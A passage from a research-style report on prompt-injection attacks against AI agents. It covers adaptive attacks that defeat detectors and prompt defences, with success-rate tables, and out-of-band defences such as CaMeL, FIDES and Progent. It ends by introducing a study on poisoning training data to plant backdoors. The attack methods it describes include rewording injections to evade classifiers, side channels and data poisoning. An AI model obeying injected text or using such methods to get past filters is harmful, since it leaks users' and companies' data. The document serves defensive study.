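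| Fixed | May 2025 | By mid-January 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | August 2026 |

The links exposed a weakness in some of the measures proposed after EchoLeak. Separating prompt parts and checking provenance both depend on the user's own message being trustworthy. In these attacks, a stranger wrote the message and the victim submitted it by clicking a link, so a system that tracked only emails and documents would have treated it as the user's request. Software would have to mark text from a link as untrusted too, or show it to the user and wait for approval. Limits on outbound requests do not depend on who wrote the message.

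### Whether Microsoft removed one flaw or the class

Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the general class of flaw. EchoLeak's exact route seems to be closed. None of the three later thefts starts from an unopened email, and all need a click, which makes them harder to carry out on a large scale. Two of them also affected a different product. This is only modest evidence that the fix worked, because researchers publish only what they happen to find.

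EchoLeak showed that an approved service can pass data on to an unapproved one. When Ravia published Copilot's list of allowed image sources in June 2025, it already included Bing and Teams. A year later, SearchLeak also sent data out through an approved service. If Microsoft had checked every service on the list for this behaviour, it might have found the weakness in Bing before Varonis did. Varonis now advises security teams to review such lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users.

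Vulnerability database entries for Copilot also support this, although less clearly. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) record two more Copilot disclosure flaws that Microsoft classified as command injection. Neither explains how the attack worked, so they show that this broad type of flaw persisted but not that anyone reused EchoLeak's methods.

Other companies' AI products have the same problem. By 2026 Willison had collected 45 posts about data theft through prompt injection (*45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*). A recent one concerns a web-fetching tool for Anthropic's Claude. Willison had admired the tool because its designers built it to prevent such theft, but the researcher Ayush Paul still found a vulnerability in it.

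Microsoft fixed particular flaws and made at least one attack route harder to use, but this class of vulnerability remains. Copilot still has to read private data and outside text, and suppliers keep finding ways for data to leave that they had not considered. To remove the vulnerability, a system would have to prevent private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out from being present together. For example, it could block all outbound requests once a stranger's text and a confidential file are in the same context window. Some newer designs track where data came from so that software can enforce such a rule without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

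## Testing prompt-injection defences against attackers who adapt

The researchers who found EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by wording their injected instructions as if for a human reader. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to the particular defence it faces. Developers have mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of known injections. A defence that blocks nearly everything on such a list may block very few adaptive attacks.

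### Defences in and around the model

The easiest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Microsoft's Spotlighting does this when it marks outside text, and prompt sandwiching does it by repeating the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. Both depend on the model following the developer's instructions even when the attacker's text, in the same context window, contradicts them.

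Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this instruction hierarchy as privilege levels for system, developer, user and tool messages. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. An email that an agent fetches arrives as a tool response, so any instructions in it rank below the user's request. This training works only if the attacks used in it resemble the ones the model meets later.

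Detectors are separate models that screen incoming text, like the classifier in Copilot. They are usually small; Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters. In the setup that *RAISED* (2026) describes, Prompt Guard 2 gives each tool response a safety score, and software replaces any response scoring below 0.5 with a notice that it contained an injection. The agent loses the whole response, including anything the user needed from it. Detectors assume that injected text looks different from legitimate text.

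Some detectors use a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. These methods assume that an attacker cannot write text that hijacks the real run but passes the test.

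The simplest output filters are ordinary application code that searches the model's answer for forbidden text, such as a password. The developer must know in advance what to search for.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which describes attacks on twelve defences. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences used prompts, three used training, four were detectors and two relied on hidden tests. Two were designed only to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

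The team used four kinds of attacker, and each one repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised its best attempts:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. The team found them unreliable and used them against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on the results of its own attempts.
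- **Search** has one language model rewrite the most promising attempts while another scores them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 took part.

Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the developers of most of them had reported rates near zero. The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. The success rate here is the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal.

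| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
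| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The two prompting defences made almost no difference to the adaptive attacker. PIGuard did best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Training did no better than prompting. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% when the attacker used search.

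People were the strongest attackers. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many contestants tried each scenario and the program had one run. Among contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

Part of the difference between the fixed and adaptive columns may come from the number of attempts alone, because the fixed attack was a single template while the search program could make hundreds of attempts. Wallace and colleagues separated the two effects in another experiment. They gave two attackers the same number of queries but let only one see the results of its earlier attempts. That attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose, so adaptation helps an attacker beyond the benefit of extra tries.

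### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test measures the share of sample attacks that get past a defence, but an attacker does not choose attacks at random. Suppose a detector blocks 990 of 1,000 known injections. Its failure rate on that test is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of the ten that work can use that one every time.

Developers can also unintentionally fit a defence to the test. A detector trained on known injections may learn their typical phrasing, which an attacker can change while keeping the same goal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that defences should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, rather than whether the retrieved text resembles an injection, as the usual defences do.

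In June 2026 He and colleagues tested defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most effective attack of each kind. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them.

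The 40 cases being easier to attack probably does not explain the whole rise, because easier cases should have raised the undefended model's failure rate too. When He and colleagues averaged over all the attacks, that model failed about equally often in both tests (33.3% and 32.1%), while PIGuard's failure rate rose from 3.3% to 33.8%.

A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. GPT-5 Mini, with no defence, resisted the fixed attack in every AgentDojo scenario that Nasr and colleagues tried, so any defence added to it would have scored 0%. The search program then broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

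An adaptive attacker can succeed with little information and few revisions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who did not know which defence was running, learned only how many times an injection had worked, and had six rounds of revision. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard still rose from 0% to 28%.

In that study, attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases when the user specified both the action and its details, but in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text said. In the second situation, an injected task can look like one of the tasks the user wanted done. An employee of the example company who asks the assistant to "deal with today's mail" therefore takes a bigger risk than one who asks for a supplier's delivery date.

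Fixed tests remain common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector benchmark from September, draws its attacks from a fixed distribution and excludes adaptive attackers. Researchers can still use such a test to compare how often detectors block harmless text, but its attack figures are weak evidence of how well detectors would stop a determined attacker.

Who designs the adaptive attack also matters. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence that removes passages irrelevant to the user's question. In a test against an attacker with full knowledge of the method, attacks succeeded 4.76% of the time on one dataset and 23.20% on another. But the developers designed that attack themselves, and it covers only one way around their defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust, because it can only show that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

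### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Training a model on a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as testing it on a fixed set. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models, so that the defenders faced an attacker that kept improving. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting an attack and finishing the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, released in 2026.

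Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 in scenarios kept out of that training. GPT-5.6 did less well on some harder sets of attacks, resisting from just over 50% to 89% of attempts, depending on the set. GPT-Red also produced the attacks that GPT-5.6 had trained on, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

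He et al. trained a defender to explain, before each tool call, how the call follows from the user's request. Their six adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 2.92% of cases on Qwen3-4B. In some of the successful attacks, the model correctly described the injected task as untrusted but still carried it out.

The most recent large test, from Google DeepMind, is Kurakin, Karande and colleagues' *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). It assigned sixteen attacking agents to each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Each could query the defending model 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario.

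When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the most robust defender was also Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted in 87% of scenarios when attackers had 150 queries and in 66% when they had all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, respectively. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in only 1% when attackers had all 320 queries. Gemini Flash models were weaker attackers and broke none or almost none of the scenarios against Argon within 150 queries.

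These figures measure how readily a model obeys injected text, not the chance of a real theft. Kurakin and colleagues had turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and they gave the attackers harmless goals. In one scenario, the agent was booking a tutoring session and the attacker wanted it to log a blood-pressure reading. The researchers chose such goals because a model that would otherwise obey injected text may refuse an action it recognises as harmful. A model that logs a stray reading might therefore still refuse to send an attacker a contract, although harmless steps can sometimes add up to a harmful result.

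### The chance of success over many attempts

The earlier example of a filter that misses one malicious email in a hundred was a case of a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A public contest gives realistic values for p. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

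| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99.99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Assuming independence, the formula gives a success rate of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

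The formula overestimates attackers' success when targets differ in difficulty. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the other 95%. The average chance per attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 99.4% after 100 attempts, but the true figure is still 5% because repeated attempts don't help in the other scenarios.

Learning has the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. In the Google DeepMind test, the attackers broke Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 26% by query 320, since 1 − 0.87^(320/150) ≈ 0.26, but they succeeded in 34%. With only 100 scenarios, this is weak evidence of learning. The same calculation for Gemini 3.8 Flash predicts its full-budget result almost exactly, though learning and differences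 in difficulty may have cancelled out.

The value of p also depends on the attacker. Opus 4.5's rate is 0.5% in the contest and 4.7% in Gray Swan's test of strong attacks. A company that uses the lower figure in the formula would badly underestimate its risk from a skilled attacker.

### The output filter that held

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of nine configurations of one chatbot against more than 20,000 attacks. The chatbot's system prompt contained three invented credentials. An attacking program, acting as an ordinary user, tried to extract the credentials with ten attacks per round and rewrote its most successful attempts for the next round. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

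The unprotected chatbot gave up its secrets within the first 25 rounds. The five defences that used prompts or checked the user's input took longer, but the attacker defeated all of them:

| Defence | Round in which the attacker got the secrets |
|---|---|
| Input checks by fixed rules and a model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Prompt that ranks system text above user text | 247 |
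| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |

Short tests would have missed most of these failures. After 25 rounds, the last defence in the table had leaked only a fragment of the prompt.

Only the two configurations with an output filter completed all 500 rounds without a recorded leak. One used the filter alone, and the other combined it with every other defence. When Deep and colleagues removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, though never a credential. They report 15,000 attacks on the filtered configurations, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

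The number of attacks makes the result look like stronger evidence than it is. The filter blocked answers that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted only such answers as leaks, so the filter was built to block almost everything they would have counted. If the model had paraphrased the prompt or put a credential into code, both the filter and the leak count could have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a check for meaning. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

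The test shows that ordinary code has an advantage, because no wording in the user's message can make a text search ignore a match. Whether that protects a company depends on the form its secrets take.

An exact-match filter suits long, distinctive strings that the developer knows in advance, such as passwords and access tokens. It works badly for a four-digit door code, because the same digits may appear in a date or a price and the filter would block harmless answers. It also misses facts that can be expressed in other words. If a contract sets a price of €40,000, an answer could disclose it as "forty thousand" or as twice last year's €20,000.

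Information can leak without appearing in any answer. Deep and colleagues saw the attacker learn about secrets by noting which questions the chatbot refused to answer. A text filter also cannot stop an agent from deleting a file, because the harm comes from the action rather than the text.

The example company's employees are allowed to read its contracts and price lists, but strangers are not, so the same sentence can be acceptable in one answer and a leak in another. A filter cannot distinguish the two from the text alone, because it also needs to know who will receive the answer.

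Credentials are easier to protect, but also easier to keep away from the model altogether. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them in separate software that performs the sensitive operation when the model calls it. The model then has no credentials to reveal, and the output filter becomes a second line of defence.

### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

Supporters of these measures can reply that a defence doesn't need to stop every attacker, because fewer people will attempt an attack that takes more time, skill or computing power. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider detectors useful, within limits, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks.

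The figures support the claim that attacks can be made harder. In the public contest, attackers needed about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safeguards outside the model can also help. VentureBeat reports that attackers targeting Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. Breaking Gemini 4 Argon took a far more capable attacker than breaking the older Gemini models.

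But a defence can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs without making the attack much harder. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. An automated attacker can make the extra 33 queries with little effort, while the company would lose nearly half of the agent's completed tasks.

Attackers can also spread the work of developing an attack over many victims. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Attackers can perfect an attack in stages, as EchoLeak's discoverers did. Anyone who buys the same commercial assistant as the example company can do this on their own copy, where the company will never see the failed attempts.

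An imperfect detector hinders attackers most when they have to practise on the live system, because failed attempts may appear in the logs and the company can limit how many messages it accepts from one sender. It also helps against people who send the same crude injection to thousands of addresses. It helps much less against someone who wants this particular company's contracts and can rehearse elsewhere. A detector may still be worth having if it does not block too much legitimate mail, but the company should not give the assistant permissions that would be safe only if the detector never failed.

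Kurakin and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should not rely only on hardening the model. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the test scenarios.

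## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from an agent's decisions

Most of the defences that adaptive attackers broke rely on a model to notice or ignore injected instructions. CaMeL is designed on the assumption that a model may obey whatever it reads, so it keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions and uses ordinary software to check each action before it takes effect. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the design in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which appeared at the IEEE's SaTML conference in 2026.

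Narisetty and colleagues call such designs out-of-band defences because the enforcement happens outside the text that the attacker can write to. They trace the idea to the reference monitor, a concept from the early 1970s. A reference monitor is software that checks every access to a protected resource. Attackers must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

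### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The program calls tools and stores their results in named variables, which the planner can refer to without seeing their contents.

A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools and can only answer questions specified in the plan, such as which date an email proposes for a meeting. Its answer goes into another variable, which the planner cannot read.

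The interpreter is ordinary code that runs the plan. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against the tool's policy, a set of rules for that tool, and allows or refuses the call. Because the interpreter sets the tags, the quarantined model cannot change the tag on its answer, whatever the answer contains.

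CaMeL protects an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database. The plan fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted values are inserted.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee of the example company tells the assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's email". Bob works for a supplier. The plan has four steps:

| Step | What carries it out | Tag on the result |
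|---|---|---|
| 1. Find Bob's latest email | The interpreter, with the mail tool | From outside the company |
| 2. Extract the address from it | The quarantined model | From outside the company (inherited from the email) |
| 3. Open the report | The interpreter, with the file tool | Company file that staff and Bob may read |
| 4. Email the report to the address | The interpreter, after checking the policy | None needed |

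Suppose an attacker has broken into Bob's account and added an instruction to the email, telling the assistant to collect the company's contracts and send them to another address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next tool call. In CaMeL, the planner finishes the plan before the interpreter opens the email, and the quarantined model has no tool for finding contracts. The contracts aren't sent because no step in the plan opens them.

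The injection can still corrupt the answer in step 2. The quarantined model might return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent would then try to send the report there. Only the policy on the mail tool can stop this. If the policy allows only recipients who may read the report, the interpreter blocks the email because the attacker is not one of them. If the policy allows any recipient, the attacker gets the report even though the agent followed its plan.

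The strict policy can also block the honest request. Bob may have a new address that is not on the list, which might be why the employee pointed to the email. Bob's new address and the attacker's would come from the same email and carry the same tag, so the interpreter would have to refuse both or ask the employee to confirm.

The attacker could also make step 2 return nothing, so the report never goes out. If the employee had asked for a summary of the email, the summary could be false. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change the text a user reads.

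### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot trigger a tool call outside the plan, and that every call in the plan must satisfy the policy for its tool. This holds no matter how the attacker words the text, even if the quarantined model follows the instructions in it.

Untrusted text can still influence which planned calls run. If the plan is to send the report when Bob's email describes it as urgent and to save a draft otherwise, whoever wrote the email decides which happens.

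*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lists conditions that agents of this kind depend on. The interpreter must run the plan exactly as written, and every tool call and every read of untrusted text must go through the monitor. The attacker must not be able to write to any source that the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, for example, cannot be one.

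The guarantee also requires that the request come from the user. CaMeL's planner would have treated the prompt in a malicious Copilot link as the user's request and written a plan that served the attacker. The planner can also misinterpret a request the user did make, and the guarantee does not cover that mistake.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels, which are ways to leak information indirectly. One leaked a private value through its effect on the agent's behaviour, and the other relied on an error that the attacker triggered.

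### Results on AgentDojo

Developers of most out-of-band defences report results on AgentDojo. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. After each run, software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

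Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within the scope of CaMeL's guarantee succeeded. That result follows largely from the design, since AgentDojo's attackers mostly try to make the agent take an action the user never requested. The 77% completion rate is more informative, because a planner that cannot read the data it retrieves might have failed much more often.

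### FIDES: labels on what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

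FIDES puts untrusted tool results into variables, so the planner sees only their names. The planner may open a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted too. Two rules govern tool calls:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data.
- **Confidentiality:** a call may send data to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

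A company can apply the integrity rule to only some arguments. For example, it could require the recipient of a message to come from trusted data but let the body include untrusted text. That policy would block the request about Bob if the address appeared in the body of the email. An address in the sender field could pass, because mail servers can authenticate senders and the company could then label that field as trusted.

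On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Once software enforced the policies, no injection succeeded against any agent they tested, but the ordinary agent's task completion fell from 84% to 42%, averaged equally over the four settings. FIDES recovered some of this loss by hiding untrusted data in variables, completing 50% of tasks under the same policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

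### Progent: permissions that cannot grow unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools. Its policies are rules that name a tool and set conditions on that tool's arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. The checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

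Injected text could influence those proposals, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new ones. A change takes effect automatically only if the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. Any other change needs approval, from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It prevents permissions from growing without approval, but it does not ensure that they shrink correctly. In the request about Bob, the first rules might allow email to any address because the right address is still unknown. After the agent reads the email, the model might narrow the rule to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept the change. If the first rules allowed no email, adding the attacker's address would need approval, and the approver would have to notice that the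 address was wrong.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacked cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, the attack success rate fell to zero, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

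| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent chooses its steps | Before it reads untrusted text | As it works, with untrusted text hidden by default | As it works, with untrusted text in view |
| What the check examines | Tags on arguments | Labels on the context and arguments | Tool names and arguments |
| Change to an existing agent | Rebuild the agent | Replace the planner | Add a checkpoint before the tools |
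| Model in the AgentDojo test | o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Successful attacks | None within scope | None | 1.0% |
| Tasks completed, undefended and defended | 84% and 77% | 84% and 50% | About equal |

The tests used different models and policies, so these figures cannot be used to rank the three designs. Progent is the easiest to install but covers the least. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires, such as steering a purchase toward the attacker's product. Like CaMeL, it does not protect text.

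### An adaptive attack on Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for out-of-band defences came from fixed attacks, which had earlier made detectors look stronger than they were. They tested Progent by attacking the model that writes its rules. They injected text that presented a malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

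A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the rule writer. The researchers ran the test three times on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
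| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the test was mild. In the workspace setting, the small model ignored the injections even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack settings. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, not an automated search. On Slack it did worse than the standard attack, probably because its gentler wording was less persuasive to the agent. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

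Progent also made this agent much less useful. Under the standard attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 27%. In the workspace setting it fell by about half, although no attacks had succeeded there without Progent. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o, so a weak rule-writing model may be part of the cause.

### What a machine-checked proof means by "secure"

A proof can cover every wording of an attack, but only for a precise definition of security. The strictest common definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets, whatever the attacker sends. Many useful agents do not meet this requirement. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests with an employee's free times reveals part of the calendar by design.

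In November 2026, Dongol proposed comparing an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use injections to distinguish two possible values of a secret, the attacker could also distinguish them using the reference agent, perhaps by sending a different message. An agent still passes if an injection makes it send the calendar, because an honest meeting request would have obtained the same calendar, but it fails if the injection also makes it send a password-reset code.

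Dongol applied the definition to 25 small model agents and checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Some of the agents follow the dual-LLM pattern. In the basic case, the plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, has the quarantined model write a reply from both, and sends it.

| Version of the agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy the notes into the reply |
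| CaMeL-style tags | Secure, whatever the quarantined model does | The monitor refuses to send anything computed from the notes, including an honest reply |
| The same tags, but the attacker sees refused requests in full | Leaks | The refused reply can contain the notes |
| The same tags, but the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | Both messages are public, but the choice between them can reveal one bit about the notes |

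The last case represents CaMeL's normal mode. Dongol did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which tags values with the conditions that led to them and is meant to close this channel. FIDES's confidentiality proof has a similar gap. Costa and colleagues prove that secret data does not flow directly into a forbidden argument, but an attacker may still learn something about that data from which tools the agent calls.

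A fence is a monitor that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol also proved that every plan is relatively secure if the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call, that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The example company could build such a fence by removing the assistant's right to send mail once it opens an outside email.

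"Relatively secure" covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes files on an attacker's orders could still meet the definition. A monitor that refuses every call would meet it too. The definition also doesn't account for how much an attacker learns at once. For example, an agent might be designed to tell anyone whether their guess at a four-digit code is right. If an injection makes it reveal the whole code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that would have told them apart.

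### Costs and replies

These designs need someone to decide which sources are trustworthy and what each tool may do. No system that Narisetty and colleagues surveyed specifies in enough detail how to label data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES as deployed treats unlabeled data as trusted, so the example company would have to remember that its contract folder contains documents written by suppliers. Progent saves work by using a language model to write rules, but the quality of those rules depends on the model and on whoever approves the exceptions.

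An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted text. If an employee asks the assistant to deal with today's mail, for example, it has to read the mail to find out which actions that involves. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks made up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

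FIDES can handle some of these tasks by restricting what the planner learns. For example, the quarantined model might answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting. The planner then receives one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to carry a new instruction. A choice among three actions would carry at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). The attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting and choose its details, because those come from the email. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test. CaMeL can instead ask the user to confirm an action, but then its security depends on the user's judgement.

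In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan written in advance cannot handle information that appears only during the task. They tested defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks are less predictable than AgentDojo's. CaMeL and Progent both kept attack success low but completed few tasks. In one task, the agent has to reorder a shirt, and the email with the checkout code also contains an injected advertisement for diet pills. A CaMeL plan could take the product number from the order history and only the code from the email, which would keep the pills out of the basket. But the planner would have to foresee that checkout needs an emailed code.

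Summers and colleagues' own system checks where the data in each call came from and, when it blocks a call, returns the reason and suggested valid sources. With the open model Qwen3 235B, it completed 61% of AgentDyn tasks, 6.5 points more than the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded. When they replaced the explanation with a generic refusal, completion fell to 10.5 points below the undefended agent. So blocking calls reduces task completion partly because the agent isn't told what to do instead. The security result is less convincing, because the test used one fixed type of attack and the system relied partly on a language model to spot instructions in text.

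Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In their own test, Progent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task because it used a model to write the rules and update them after tool calls.

Newer designs try to keep the protection without losing so many tasks. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, just before each tool call, where the data came from and whether the user's request authorises the effect. Across eight benchmarks, it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. A small adaptive attack failed on all 30 targets, but if the targets were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The tested version can also restore some calls that one of its checks blocked,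 and can alter others without rechecking them. The full security proof applies to a stricter version that does neither.

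## The 250-document experiment and the defences against poisoning

CaMeL and similar designs rely on a trustworthy model to choose an agent's actions. If someone tampered with that model's training data, it may have a backdoor, and then even a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted text can serve the attacker. Researchers used to assume that larger models were harder to poison, because an attacker's documents would make up a smaller share of the training data.

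In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried.

### The experiment

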